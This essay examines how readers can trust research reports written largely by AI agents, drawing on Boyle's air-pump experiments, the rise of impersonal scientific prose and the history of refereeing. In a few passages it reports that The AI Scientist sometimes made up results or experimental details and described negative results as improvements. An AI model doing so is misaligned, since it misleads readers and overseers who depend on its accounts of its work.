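# Attribution and provenance standards for research written largely by AI systems

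## Research reports written by AI systems and what their readers cannot see

An AI research agent is a computer system that carries out research steps on its own, such as writing code, running experiments, proving results or drafting papers. Most agents now run on a large language model, a program that learns statistical patterns from huge amounts of text and produces new text one piece at a time. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), an August survey of these systems, counts a system as an agent if it chooses the next action in at least one stage of the research, but not if a researcher directs every step.

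Machines took part in research well before language models could write. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, gives first place to Adam, a robot of the 2000s. Adam represented competing hypotheses about yeast genes in formal logic, chose experiments to tell them apart, ran those experiments with laboratory robotics and revised the probability of each hypothesis. Ding and colleagues observe that Adam and its successors logged their hypotheses in machine-readable form, so an outsider could audit each claim. Agents built on language models instead produce a paper in ordinary scientific prose, and readers cannot see most of the work behind it.

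Here, a report is the finished document that presents research to readers, whether a journal paper, a preprint or a technical report. A claim is a single statement in a report that can be true or false on its own, such as a measured number, a lemma in a proof or an interpretation of a graph. An artifact is a file that the research produces along the way, such as code, data, a log, a result file or a formal proof. Readers can see the claims in a report, but they can check the artifacts only if the authors release them.

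### From a question to a finished paper

The AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and university partners, carries out the whole research process in machine learning, where experiments are computer programs. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system works, using models from 2025.

A person names a research area. The system then generates proposals, each with a hypothesis and an experimental plan. It searches a database of published papers and discards proposals that are too similar to existing work. A language model writes code for an experiment, and the system runs it. If the code crashes, the system labels the attempt "buggy", stores the error message and may try to fix the code later. If the code runs, the system plots the results, and a model that can read images criticises the plots.

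Each attempt becomes a node in a tree, and the system extends several branches at once, favouring those with better scores. The search has four stages: building a working prototype, tuning settings, running the main experiments, and running ablations, in which the system removes one component at a time to see what it contributed. After each stage, a language model picks the best node, and the next stage starts from it. Some nodes repeat an experiment with different random seeds (the starting numbers that determine a program's random choices) so that the paper can report an average and a spread.

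One model condenses the journal of experiments into a summary. Another writes the paper from that summary and the plots, adds citations and revises the text over several rounds. An Automated Reviewer, also a language model, then produces five reviews of the finished paper and merges them into a verdict. Generating a paper takes from several hours to more than 15 hours.

Approval by another model is often the only check an agent's paper has passed. Yamada and colleagues compared the Automated Reviewer's decisions with those of a real conference in 2025. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on accepted and on rejected papers, was 66%. Human committees scored the same in a 2021 experiment at another conference, where two committees judged the same papers. But the Automated Reviewer accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for the human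 committees. The comparison is rough because the two sets of papers differ, but the Automated Reviewer looks lenient. It also reads only the manuscript, not the experiment logs, and it predicts whether a conference would accept a paper, not whether any particular claim in it is true.

The team then tested the system's work on human reviewers by submitting three of its papers, with the organisers' consent, to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. One paper reported that a method meant to help neural networks generalise had failed. It received scores of 6, 7 and 6, enough for acceptance at a workshop that took about 70% of submissions, and the team withdrew it as planned. No human had edited the text, but for this paper people had chosen one of 25 ideas, one of 8 experimental attempts and one of 24 write-ups.

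Yamada and colleagues reply that the chosen paper would have existed in the same form, alongside many others, even if no one had selected it. That is right as an answer to who wrote the paper. But a reader weighing the result still has reason to ask about the other 23 write-ups, and the paper could not mention the selection because the system had finished writing it before anyone chose.

Worse, the team's own examination of the code showed that about 57% of the test examples also appeared in the training data, because the program had drawn both sets at random from the same source without checking for duplicates. A test set is supposed to measure performance on examples that were not used in training. The workshop reviewers' main requests were for a clearer motivation, other network designs and a wider range of tasks. None of these concerned the overlap, which a reader had little chance of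 suspecting from the prose alone.

Kosmos, a system from Edison Scientific, works on data from the natural sciences. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report in *Kosmos* that a scientist supplies a dataset and an open-ended goal, and the system runs for up to 12 hours. In each cycle it launches up to ten tasks, some analysing the data and some searching the literature. It stores summaries of the results in a shared record and uses that record to propose the next tasks. An average run executes 42,000 lines of code and goes through 1,500 papers. At the end, the system writes three or four reports in which every statement cites either a published paper or the notebook of code that produced it.

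One Kosmos run used measurements of small molecules in the brains of cooled mice, taken from a then-unpublished study. Kosmos found the same dominant change in nucleotide chemistry as the human researchers, with almost identical effect sizes. It also ruled out a rival explanation, that the brain was making new nucleotides from scratch, but the dataset could not settle that point because it recorded levels at one moment and no rates of production.

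The wider evaluation shows the same slide from measurement to interpretation. Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three Kosmos reports and asked scientists to test them without seeing the system's own code or citations. Overall, 79.4% of the statements held up. The figure was 85.5% for statements from data analysis, 82.1% for those from the literature, and 57.9% for those that combined the two into an interpretation. Three reports are a small sample, but the gap is wide, and readers are most likely to remember the interpretations.

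### Where people come in, and what they release

Kosmos analyses data that others have collected. People usually do more when an agent's hypotheses need a new physical experiment. In the Virtual Lab, a project in which language-model agents designed nanobodies (small antibody fragments) in simulated meetings, a person set the agenda, fixed the tool scripts and ran the laboratory validation (*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, 2026). A newer laboratory at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden automates more of the work. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) describes a system that proposes questions about yeast, recommends experiments and evaluates the outcomes, while human scientists still set priorities and judge what the findings mean. The field also matters, because in mathematics a candidate solution often costs almost nothing to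 verify, whereas each biomedical test is slow, expensive and only partly informative (*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik, 2026).

A person can closely supervise research without carrying out any of it. *Vibe physics* (Schwartz, 2026) describes how the physicist Matthew Schwartz guided Anthropic's model Claude through a calculation in particle theory over two weeks and more than 110 drafts, using only text prompts and never touching a file. Readers could correctly call both the resulting paper and the workshop paper machine-made, even though an expert followed Claude's work throughout and the people behind the workshop paper sorted finished outputs.

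Ding and colleagues screened 125 candidate works and coded 24 runnable systems from their full texts. In 88% of these systems, a human can take part at some point. That percentage includes systems where a person only chooses the topic or supplies a code template, as well as those where a person approves each step, so readers cannot tell from it how often a person checks the results.

Of the 24 systems in the survey, 83% come with public code and 71% with the prompts, the written instructions to the model. Only 38% come with the random seeds or execution traces (step-by-step logs of a run) that an outsider would need to reproduce a particular result. The developers of 67% of the systems disclose how they selected the results they present.

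One person coded the small sample behind these percentages. A second coder reviewed ten of the systems using only their abstracts, and the two agreed on released artifacts in 90% of cases but on selection in only 60%, so the figures for code and traces are more reliable than the one for selection. Ding and colleagues did not test whether the released code still runs.

Nine systems in the survey use their results to guide later choices. In seven of them, an internal score or a reviewing model triggers the next round. For an eighth, the released material does not show how the feedback works. CAMEO, a materials-science platform from 2020 that predates language-model agents, is the only one in which a physical measurement determines the next step.

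Autonomy labels will not help the reader much either. Ding and colleagues put The AI Scientist at level 4 of their scale because its results shape its next step. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), another survey, puts the same system at level 2 of a different scale because people must still judge whether its output is valid, new and reproducible. Both placements are defensible, but neither identifies which claims in a given paper a person examined.

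### Relying on work one cannot check

It would be unfair to hold agents to a standard that human science has never met. Scientists do not check most of what they believe either. They rely on testimony, which in philosophy means any case where a person believes something because someone else said or wrote it. The handbook chapter *Trust in Science* describes the underlying relation, epistemic dependence, in which one person has the evidence and it is more rational for another to rely on that person than to spend the time and effort needed to acquire and understand it.

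Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) gave the classic argument that relying on other people's inquiry is rational and that research cannot do without it. Suppose Anna has evidence for a proposition and Ben has none, but Ben has good grounds for thinking that Anna has carried out the necessary inquiry. Ben's belief in the proposition is then reasonable, but his grounds are about Anna and add nothing to the case for the proposition itself. So a chain of such reliance, however long, has to end with someone who has the evidence.

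Ben can sometimes check for himself, but he may lack the equipment, the training or even the ability to understand Anna's reasons. Hardwig argues that if Ben insisted on checking everything, his beliefs would be cruder and less reliable. The same holds among experts. Hardwig's main example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and separate groups then measured 300,000 events to isolate the 47 that mattered. In such a collaboration, many authors do not know how the team arrived at a given number in the paper. On this view, most footnotes are appeals to authority, and scientists repeat one another's experiments only when the result is important and something about it looks wrong.

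Hardwig argues that either a person can know something "vicariously", without possessing the evidence, or only the research community as a whole knows it. Some philosophers dispute the premise that someone in Ben's position has no evidence. Almassi (2007), for example, rejects it in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* while accepting that experts depend on one another. The dispute changes little for a reader of scientific reports, since on either view Ben needs some reason to think that an inquiry took place.

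That reason is harder to find when an agent wrote the report. If a human team prints a measurement that nobody made, someone has usually lied or blundered badly, and Hardwig notes that scientific communities react with horror when a fraud is discovered. A language model can produce a false result without any motive to deceive. Yamada and colleagues report that The AI Scientist occasionally made up entire results or experimental details and sometimes described a negative result as an improvement. When this happens, readers who trace the claim back to its source won't find a person who had evidence for it.

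A human name on the paper solves this problem only if that person can check the work. Schwartz deliberately chose a calculation he was confident he could do himself. A supervisor who could not have done it would be in the same position as Ben and the reader.

### Three sentences in the same prose

A report on a new way of training neural networks might state that the method cuts errors by four percentage points, that the gain does not depend on the random seed, and that the method works because it discourages memorisation. A second laboratory reran the experiment behind the first claim. A reviewing model passed the second after reading the draft but not the logs. The drafting model wrote the third without any evidence, because it was plausible and papers normally include an explanation. The report states all three with the same confidence, so readers cannot tell them apart and must trust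 or distrust them all equally, which would be a mistake either way.

Much of the missing information exists at some point, because an agent works through files and commands that a computer can record. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes storing these traces, along with intermediate data and code, so that others can search them for incompetent or fraudulent work. Some evidence suggests that better access would help reviewers. In a test with planted errors, *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) compared human reviewers who could question an auditing agent with reviewers who had only the paper and its code. The share of reported findings that matched a planted error was nine times as high in the group with the agent. Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, but even the group without the agent had the code, which many readers do not get.

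Whether a report's claims are well supported is a separate question from plagiarism, copyright and the detection of machine-written text. Plagiarism concerns whether words or ideas belong to someone else, and copyright concerns who may own and reuse them. Copied and original sentences alike can be well supported or baseless. Even a perfect detector would only identify who or what wrote each sentence. That wouldn't establish whether a claim had been tested, since a researcher can write one that nobody ever tested and an agent can draft one that three laboratories have confirmed.

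## How named witnesses and detailed narratives made experiments believable

When experiments first became a regular way of studying nature in seventeenth-century England, few readers could watch a trial, and the rest had to decide whether to believe someone else's account of it. Robert Boyle, a wealthy aristocrat who experimented on air, developed practices that made such accounts easier to believe. *Pump and Circumstance* (Shapin, 1984) reconstructs these practices from Boyle's writings. *Leviathan and the Air-Pump* (Shapin and Schaffer, 1985) sets them within his quarrel with the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who denied that experiments could give philosophy the certainty it needed.

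Boyle wanted readers to agree on what had happened in a particular trial, which he called a matter of fact, even if they did not yet agree on why. Earlier philosophers had kept the word "knowledge" for conclusions as certain as those of geometry and had called everything else opinion. Boyle and his allies thought that physical explanations could only ever be probable. They compared nature to a clock. Anyone can read the hour from its hands, but more than one mechanism could be driving them. Observers could still be "morally certain" of matters of fact, by which Boyle meant as certain as a judge must be to pass a death sentence.

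A lone observer could not establish a matter of fact, however careful he was. Shapin explains in *The House of Experiment in Seventeenth-Century England* that writers of the period thought human perception had been corrupt since the Fall of Adam and was open to bias from self-interest. They hoped that observing and judging in company would limit these faults. Boyle therefore needed more witnesses than could fit in a room.

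### A pump, a way of writing and a code of manners

Shapin sorts Boyle's resources into three "technologies". The material technology was the air-pump, which produced the effects. The literary technology was a way of writing that made those effects known to people who had not seen them. The social technology was a set of conventions for how experimenters should treat one another and one another's claims.

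*Seeing and Believing*, a chapter in Shapin and Schaffer (1985), describes the pump that Robert Hooke and an instrument maker named Greatorex built for Boyle in 1658 and 1659. A glass globe of about 30 quarts sat above a brass cylinder with a piston inside. The operator cranked the piston down and opened a stopcock, letting air pass from the globe into the cylinder. He then closed the stopcock, pulled out a small valve and forced the piston back up to drive the air out. Each stroke took more effort than the last.

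Boyle's air pump leaked. He sealed the stopcock with pitch, resin and wood ash, poured salad oil around the piston, and patched cracked glass with a paste of quicklime and cheese scrapings. A trial could establish a fact about air only if people agreed that the pump was tight enough. Hobbes disagreed and maintained that the pump's globe was full the whole time.

The air pump was expensive. Shapin puts its price at £25 or more, above Hooke's yearly salary at the Royal Society, the scientific society founded in London in 1660. He can trace at most seven pumps in the decade after its invention, so almost no one who read about the pump would ever see one.

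The conventions about manners mattered because Boyle wanted his critics to become contributors. He held that a philosopher should dispute findings freely but treat people civilly, since an insulted opponent is harder to convert. He praised the diligence of Franciscus Linus, a Jesuit who rejected his explanations but did experiments of his own. He publicly but politely refuted Hobbes, who attacked the whole practice of elaborate experiments. Boyle pointed out that neither man had denied anything he reported as an experiment, and in Linus's case he took this as evidence that he had reported the facts correctly. This was weaker evidence than he suggested, because a critic without a pump had little basis for denying his reports.

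### More witnesses

Boyle borrowed his reasoning about witnesses from the criminal courts. One witness could not convict a man of murder, but two of equal credit ordinarily could, because their separate probabilities added up. Thomas Sprat, who wrote the Royal Society's first history, argued that people who accepted two or three witnesses in matters of life and property should be satisfied with sixty or a hundred in matters of knowledge. The comparison overstates the strength of the experimenters' evidence. Agreement among witnesses counts for most when each could have been wrong independently, but a hundred people watching one leaky pump will all see the same misleading result.

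The most direct way to add witnesses was to perform experiments in public. Members of the Royal Society had the pump carried into their ordinary meeting rooms, and Boyle often mentioned in print that a trial had taken place before an audience. For important trials he named the people present and gave their qualifications. In the trial he cared about most, he put a mercury barometer inside the globe and watched the column fall as the air came out. He named as witnesses John Wallis, Seth Ward and Christopher Wren, all professors of mathematics, and said he was glad to have such judicious ones. Boyle thought a good witness had to understand the subject and report faithfully.

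Hooke wanted to make naming witnesses routine. He proposed that the Society keep a register of experiments and that a certain number of those present sign each entry as witnesses of the whole proceeding. Each entry would then identify specific people who had watched the experiment, instead of just stating that people had watched.

Few people could join these audiences. Hobbes complained that the Royal Society's meeting place was not public, since an ordinary person could not walk in and give an opinion. Most of the trials Shapin could locate did take place in private homes, usually those of gentlemen, where the owner decided who could enter. Some guests came to be impressed, and they added names to a report but little scrutiny. The Society's members used the pump to entertain the Danish ambassador in 1661 and the Duchess of Newcastle in 1667, and the diarist Samuel Pepys recorded that the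 duchess was full of admiration.

Replication was a second way to gain witnesses, and in principle a better one, because people who repeat an experiment don't have to take anyone's word for it. Boyle wrote *New Experiments Physico-Mechanical* (1660), his first book on the pump, as a letter to a nephew, with enough instruction for him to repeat the trials, but hardly anyone managed to do so. Preparing a sequel in 1668, Boyle said that in five or six years he had heard of only one or two other working pumps and one or two new experiments. By 1680 he was openly discouraged, and explained that he had recorded small details partly because he expected that nobody, himself included, would ever repeat many of the experiments.

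The written account therefore had to make experiments believable. Shapin coined the term virtual witnessing for writing that describes an experiment so vividly that readers don't need to attend or repeat it. This allows an experiment to have many more witnesses than a room can hold.

### Writing for people who were not there

Boyle apologised for being long-winded but gave three reasons for including so much circumstantial detail, meaning particulars of the apparatus, the procedure and what went on around them. Readers who wanted to repeat a trial would need it. Readers would distrust a bare statement of a new and surprising result. Everyone else could use the detail to form an idea of the trial clear enough to reason from. He also defended his overlong sentences, saying he would rather break the rules of rhetoric than leave out something useful.

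Boyle's pictures served the same purpose. Engravings were costly, so natural philosophers used few of them, but Boyle paid for a shaded drawing of the pump he owned and another of a mouse lying dead inside the pump's globe. A simple diagram would have explained how such a pump works, while the realistic engraving also suggested that this pump existed and that someone had used it.

Boyle suspected other writers, including the alchemists, of describing experiments they had never performed. He advised readers to disbelieve a chemical experiment unless the author claimed to have done it or named a credible person who had. He applied the same test to the French mathematician Blaise Pascal, who had described some trials conducted under water but never expressly said he had tried them. Pascal might have been so sure of his reasoning that he wrote down what he thought must happen. Boyle did not accuse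 him of lying, but he would not count the trials as facts.

Boyle also told readers when his air pump leaked or would not work, and he wrote two essays on unsuccessful experiments. The essays could reassure beginners who got poor results. More important, publishing his failures made him look less likely to be hiding evidence against his claims.

Boyle separated his observations from his interpretations. In *New Experiments* he promised to leave "a conspicuous interval" on the page between each narrative and any discussion of its meaning, so that readers could read the experiments without the reflections. The book describes 43 numbered experiments, with a modest amount of interpretation between them.

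When Boyle discussed causes, he often used "perhaps", "it seems" and "it is not improbable". He told his nephew that he did this on purpose, and that he dared to speak confidently of very few things except matters of fact. A reader who knew this could judge from the phrasing alone how sure Boyle was of a claim.

Boyle treated other authors similarly, citing them as witnesses to what had happened rather than as judges of what it meant. Under this rule, Aristotle's opinion on why water rises in a pipe would carry no weight, but an obscure traveller's report of seeing it rise might carry some. Boyle said he had avoided studying Descartes, Gassendi and even Bacon thoroughly, so that no system would prejudice him.

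### What the narratives left out

No report can list every circumstance that might affect an experiment, so even Boyle's longest narratives included only some of them. In Shapin's view, Boyle also chose which failures to report.

In 1662 the Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens used his own pump to produce an effect called anomalous suspension, in which water stayed up in a tube where Boyle's explanation implied that it should fall. Boyle replied that he did not question Huygens's reasoning, only how tight his pump was. Blaming the machine was courteous and spared both men's reputations. But Boyle never mentioned the finding in print, which was a serious omission. He later complained that others had added almost nothing to his experiments, which, as Shapin remarks, was not entirely straightforward.

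Boyle moved the line between fact and interpretation when it suited him. He claimed that his trials had shown that air has a "spring", or elasticity, and declined to say what caused it. He sometimes called the spring a hypothesis or a doctrine, but in practice he treated it as a fact that readers were not supposed to dispute, although nobody had seen a spring the way they had seen a column of mercury fall. Readers can see from a gap on the page where an author has separated fact from interpretation, but they still have to judge whether the gap is in the right place.

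Boyle's credibility also came from outside the text. He described himself as a humble "under-builder" of knowledge, but his readers knew he was a son of the Earl of Cork, so his humility looked like a choice. *The pharmakon of 'If'* (Wintroub, 2019) describes the underlying assumption that gentlemen had the money and education to speak freely, while women and the lower classes depended on others and so could not speak credibly about the truth. In 1667, the Royal Society chose Arthur Coga, who was poor and possibly mad, to receive a transfusion of sheep's blood. Shapin notes that Coga was also a Cambridge graduate, so the members could believe his account of how he felt.

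Rank was a poor guide to honesty even by the standards of the time. Wintroub points out that the Boyle family's noble ancestry was a fiction and that manuals of courtesy taught ambitious men to pass for gentlemen, so people could learn to fake the signs of trustworthiness.

### The people who worked the pump

Boyle had help with most of this work, and assistants often did the hands-on part. *The Invisible Technician* (Shapin, 1989) examines their role. Science Musings (1990), a science column that retells the article, describes a crowded laboratory where Boyle directed and dictated while others built apparatus, prepared chemicals and performed experiments. Contemporaries called these workers laborants, operators or, most often, servants.

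Boyle hardly ever named his assistants. The notable exception was Denis Papin, a medical graduate who had published scientific work before Boyle employed him. Papin improved the air pump by adding a second cylinder and valves that opened and closed automatically. He planned and organised a large part of the experiments he performed for Boyle and wrote up the results, but Boyle still claimed sole authorship.

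This was ordinary behaviour for an employer. Servants sold their labour for wages and had no part in political life, and English society treated a servant's voice as "included in" the master's, much as a wife's was in her husband's. On that view, testimony from the servant who turned the crank could add nothing to Boyle's.

Naming witnesses but not operators was a bad rule for experiments, because the operator was often the person best placed to notice a slipping valve or a misread scale. Boyle's readers learned the names of three professors who had watched the mercury fall, but not who had worked the pump. They also could not tell which observations Boyle had made and which he had taken from an assistant, although he had demanded the same information from the alchemists.

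### Historians' objections

Historians have disputed this account on several grounds. In a later book, *A Social History of Truth* (1994), Shapin argued that trust between gentlemen decided which facts people accepted. Schuster attacks this idea in *Schuster and Taylor vs Shapin on the 'Origin of Modern Science'*. He and his colleague Alan Taylor re-examined the book's examples and concluded that Boyle believed reports that suited his theory of matter and his hydrostatics, and rejected reports that did not. On this reading, Boyle's talk of plain facts was a pose he adopted in a contest between rival theories.

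Boyle's treatment of divers fits this criticism rather well. He dismissed what "ignorant divers" said about underwater pressure and preferred the results of his own apparatus, but he accepted divers' testimony about sea temperatures. Divers had the same low rank in both cases, so rank alone cannot explain the difference.

Schuster gives another example from the Royal Society. In 1679 Hooke proposed that when two substances mix, the particles of one can settle into gaps in the other, so that a mixture of metals should be denser than the average of its ingredients. A committee supervised a series of trials, and Hooke reported them at weekly meetings, where the Society registered the results. One mixture of tin and lead turned out less dense than it should have been. Hooke said this result challenged Archimedes, meaning that it could not be right, and the Fellows accepted this without question.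 They relied on theory to decide which result counted, even though they had witnesses, a committee and a register.

Schuster and Taylor also found that the Fellows regularly repeated, retested and witnessed experiments before accepting them. The Society left these steps out of its published news and presented itself as an impartial reporter of what others had supplied, so readers missed some of the best reasons to believe what it published.

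Boyle's devices could still persuade a reader that a trial had taken place and had gone roughly as described. Whether that reader then changed his mind about air or metals depended on what else he believed, and Schuster's criticism seems right on this point.

Another critic, the historian of alchemy Lawrence Principe, has argued that little in Boyle's way of writing was new. Trustworthy observers also witnessed experiments outside England, at the Accademia del Cimento in Florence, at Athanasius Kircher's museum in Rome and in the groups that preceded the Paris Academy of Sciences. The Florentines also avoided guessing at causes. These parallels weaken any explanation that rests on English manners or on English politics after the civil war. They also suggest that the devices addressed a general problem, since people in quite different societies arrived at similar ones.

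Michael Hunter, a leading Boyle scholar, accuses the 1985 book of reducing Boyle's method to social and political interests, and Rose-Mary Sargent holds that it neglects his reasoning about evidence. Shapin and Schaffer responded to such criticism in a new introduction in 2011, though they said it was not their job to defend the book. They wrote that their critics had not engaged with its evidence and that Hunter rarely disputed a factual claim. One reviewer thought they had based experiment on mere convention, and they replied that historians with such a view would hardly have described the physical labour of experimenting at such length. That reply is fair, but it does not settle how much the written accounts persuaded people and how much the experiments themselves did.

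### What each device did for a distant reader

Each of these practices gave a different kind of help to a reader who lived far from Oxford and owned no air pump. He could write to a named witness, whose reputation would suffer along with Boyle's if the story proved false. He could tell from the witness's qualifications whether that person could have understood what he saw. Signatures in Hooke's register would have fixed the list of witnesses on the day, so that nobody could later add a famous name or withdraw his own.

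Boyle's detailed procedure let readers attempt the trial themselves or, failing that, look for where it might have gone wrong. The other details and the engravings helped them picture a particular event, not just consider a general claim about air. Reports of unsuccessful trials gave them some idea of how often the pump failed and some reason to think that Boyle was not hiding those failures.

Boyle separated his narrative of an experiment from his discussion of it, so a reader could accept the result and reject the explanation. His wording, hedged in some places and confident in others, showed how far he would vouch for each statement. When he cited another author, the reader could treat the citation as a further observation rather than an opinion.

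A skilful writer who had never used a pump could have imitated the detail, the reports of failure, the spacing and the hedges. Inventing witnesses would have been riskier, because Wallis could have said he was never there.

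## How reports became impersonal, and what impersonal prose can vouch for

Boyle wrote in the first person, admitted his failures and named the professors who watched his pump experiments. A scientist today is more likely to write that "samples were heated to 80 degrees", which leaves out who heated them, who watched and who decided that the result counted. The Royal Society's statutes of 1663 already required experimenters to state matters of fact "without any prefaces, apologies, or rhetorical flourishes", according to Moessner's *The influence of the Royal Society on 17th-century scientific writing*. But plain reports could still be personal, and scientists kept writing personal ones for well over a century.

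### Three hundred years of one journal

Atkinson (1996), in *The Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society of London, 1675–1975*, followed the change in the Society's own journal. He read the articles for broad features of the genre and counted grammatical features with a technique that the linguist Douglas Biber had developed on twentieth-century English. Moessner reports that Atkinson's collection contained 243,304 words from seven dates spaced fifty years apart. Half came from the physical sciences and mathematics and 37% from the life sciences, in line with what the journal had published.

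Biber's technique works because certain linguistic features tend to appear together. "Involved" writing has many present-tense verbs and often uses "I" and "you". Narrative writing has many past-tense verbs and often uses "he", "she" and "they". Abstract writing has many passives. To score a text, a researcher counts each feature per 1,000 words, puts the counts on a common scale so that frequent features do not outweigh rare ones, and adds them up.

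Articles in the *Transactions* became steadily less involved and less narrative between 1675 and 1975. Their scores for abstract style fell until 1725, then rose, and fell again after 1925, so the common complaint that scientific writing has become steadily more passive does not fit this journal well.

Atkinson links these changes to the Society's social history. In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, articles centred on the author and followed the manners of polite society. In the nineteenth, specialists wanted methods and precise results, and the focus shifted to the thing under study, though some gentlemanly habits survived. By the late twentieth century, theoretical discussion had replaced experiments and methods as the main focus.

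Articles also became less courteous. According to *Referring to Others in the Scientific Journal Article*, early authors often praised one another, and when they criticised a colleague they tried to explain his supposed error, much as Boyle had blamed Huygens's pump. The praise later disappeared. Articles also grew longer than the letters they had started as. By the rough figures in the Royal Society's *trends over 360 years of publishing* (2025), they averaged more than 50 pages around 1900 and have been shorter since.

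Grammatical scores are only a loose guide to whether a reader can tell who did the work. Moessner scored six seventeenth-century texts on the same scales. Boyle's, from 1669, used first-person pronouns most often but scored as the least involved, because it had few present-tense verbs and seldom addressed the reader. Biber's groupings may also fit older English poorly, a problem Atkinson recognised.

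### Two ways of removing the observer

Daston (1992), in *Objectivity and the Escape from Perspective*, connects the impersonal style to the growth of science. Before the mid-nineteenth century, scientists judged a report partly by the person who made it. When the Paris Academy of Sciences repeatedly failed to reproduce the glowing barometers of the mathematician Johann Bernoulli, its secretary blamed the oddness of nature rather than doubt Bernoulli's word. Yet the Academy remained unpersuaded by many reports from illiterate peasants who had seen meteorites fall, although the peasants were right.

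That system depended on scientists who knew one another or could make enquiries. By the middle of the nineteenth century, laboratories had larger staffs, journals circulated overseas, and observers with very different training had to pool their measurements. Scientists came to value what Daston calls aperspectival objectivity, the ideal that any observer could replace any other. This meant removing whatever was peculiar to one observer, such as nationality, keen eyesight or a colourful style.

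Mechanical objectivity, which Daston has studied with the historian Peter Galison, means restraining judgment and interpretation. Everyone tends to interpret, so observers can agree and still be interpreting. If every anatomist who draws a liver tidies it into a typical one, the drawings will match and show no personal quirks, but none of the anatomists will have held back judgment. Conversely, an astronomer with slow reactions might record the moment a star crosses a wire without interpreting anything, but record it later than a quicker colleague would.

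Scientists tried to achieve mechanical objectivity with cameras and self-recording instruments. In Daston's *The Moral Economy of Science* (1995), the photograph is the emblem of this hope. A coloured drawing often gave a better likeness, but a photograph seemed free of human intervention. The physiologist Claude Bernard suggested that an uneducated man who knew no theory might notice facts that a theorist would miss.

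Making observers interchangeable had drawbacks. Reports stopped mentioning details Boyle would have included, such as the observer's head cold or the telescope's wobble. Rare skill also lost standing, because nobody could explain it to a stranger. The physiologist Étienne-Jules Marey asked what use a doctor's fine sense of the pulse was to science if the doctor could not describe it, and he campaigned for instruments that would record the pulse instead.

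Scientific reporting never became completely impersonal. Physicists trained in Franz Neumann's seminar at Königsberg, founded in 1834, still chose among colleagues' measurements according to how careful they knew each colleague to be, and scientists who stopped writing "I" in their articles continued to sign them.

Using a computer to do the research does not make it mechanically objective either. The AI Scientist's choice of its best experiment is a judgment, even though no person makes it, and impersonal prose hides such judgments as easily as it hides a scientist's.

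### Numbers for people who distrust each other

In *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, Porter (1996) argues that scientists and officials bind themselves to impersonal rules when other people will not accept their judgment. He calls quantification a "technology of distance" because people may accept a number from someone whose word they would not take.

One of his main examples is the US Army Corps of Engineers. A 1936 law allowed the Corps to build a flood-control project only if it found that the benefits would exceed the costs. Friendly committees in Congress rarely asked how the engineers had reached their figures. Then railways and electricity companies, which saw the projects as unfair competition, sent people to the hearings to attack the calculations.

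The Corps also fought a rival agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, over who should build a large dam on the Kings River in California. A presidential directive made the choice depend on whether irrigation or flood control would bring more benefit, but the agencies calculated benefits by different methods and got conflicting answers. The fight lasted more than a decade. It helped push the government towards one set of rules for everybody, and the engineers gave up their discretion because too few people trusted them to use it.

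Porter sees the same pattern in science. Social scientists and biologists took up statistical tests before physicists did. The tests entered psychology largely through educational testing and parapsychology, the study of supposed psychic powers. Parapsychologists faced so much suspicion that they needed any sign of objectivity they could get.

Porter adds that statistical rules can stop researchers from fudging their results only if those researchers are honest enough not to make up the data. Rules for significance testing cover how researchers get from data to a conclusion but not where the data came from, so a correct test is worthless if an AI agent invented the numbers.

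### Referees came late

Csiszar (2015) shows in *Objectivities in Print* that journal refereeing is fairly recent and that its founders had a different purpose for it than checking what impersonal prose conceals. Readers today may assume that referees do this checking.

In 1830 the mathematician Charles Babbage counted papers to separate the Royal Society's serious men of science from its many members who were merely well connected. Of 714 Fellows, 109 had published in the *Transactions*, and only 72 had done so at least twice. A doctor named Augustus Granville then examined how the Society chose papers. He found that a committee voted on them and rarely asked a specialist, so a sculptor, a painter and a botanist might help decide whether to publish a paper on anatomy.

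On the advice of William Whewell, a Cambridge professor, the Society began asking for written reports on the papers it received. Whewell wanted to publish the reports to show the public what British science was achieving. He worked on the first one with a younger mathematician, John Lubbock, and they disagreed at once. Whewell wanted to bring out what was new in the paper, and Lubbock wanted to point out its errors.

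Lubbock's idea of a referee eventually won. But the early promoters worried mainly about the public standing of science, and Csiszar finds that none of them described the journals as a body of reliable knowledge that needed protection. Referees became gatekeepers only towards the end of the century.

By then, many readers knew nothing about the authors. John Shaw Billings, an American doctor and bibliographer, complained in 1881 that foreign readers had no clue to an author's character except that his work appeared "in good company". Daston quotes the same complaint from *The Lancet*, which wanted editors to screen out writers whose neighbours knew them to be "constitutionally incapable of telling the simple, literal truth".

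Refereeing spread slowly. In 1936 Albert Einstein was indignant to learn that an American journal had shown his manuscript to an outside specialist. Csiszar doubts that letters, private contacts and judgments of character ever stopped mattering. So while scientists were giving up the personal style, many readers could still rely on what they knew about the author personally, or on an editor who knew the author.

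### When false reports are just as convincing

This history supports an argument about reports that AI systems write:

1. Impersonal prose hides who observed and who judged.
2. Readers could accept such prose because trained people and institutions stood behind it and had to answer for it.
3. An AI system can write the same prose whether or not anyone did the work.
4. Therefore the prose no longer helps readers tell good reports from bad ones.

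Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, offer a way to make the conclusion exact. They ask how much a reader should learn from the fact that a piece of research looks convincing. Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the answer:

odds after reading = odds before reading × Pr(convincing | true) / Pr(convincing | false)

Here Pr(convincing | true) is the probability that a true report looks convincing, and Pr(convincing | false) is the probability that a false one does. Statisticians call the fraction a likelihood ratio. If it equals 1, looking convincing is no evidence that a report is true.

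Some invented figures illustrate the effect. Suppose a reader thinks a report is as likely to be true as false, and true reports look convincing 90% of the time. If false reports look convincing only 10% of the time, the ratio of the two rates is 9, and a reader who finds the report convincing should be 90% confident that it is true. If false reports look convincing 80% of the time, the ratio drops to 1.125 and the reader should be only about 53% confident, although true reports are as convincing as before. A more sceptical reader, who starts out thinking that one such claim in ten is true, would reach 50% in the first case and 11% in the second.

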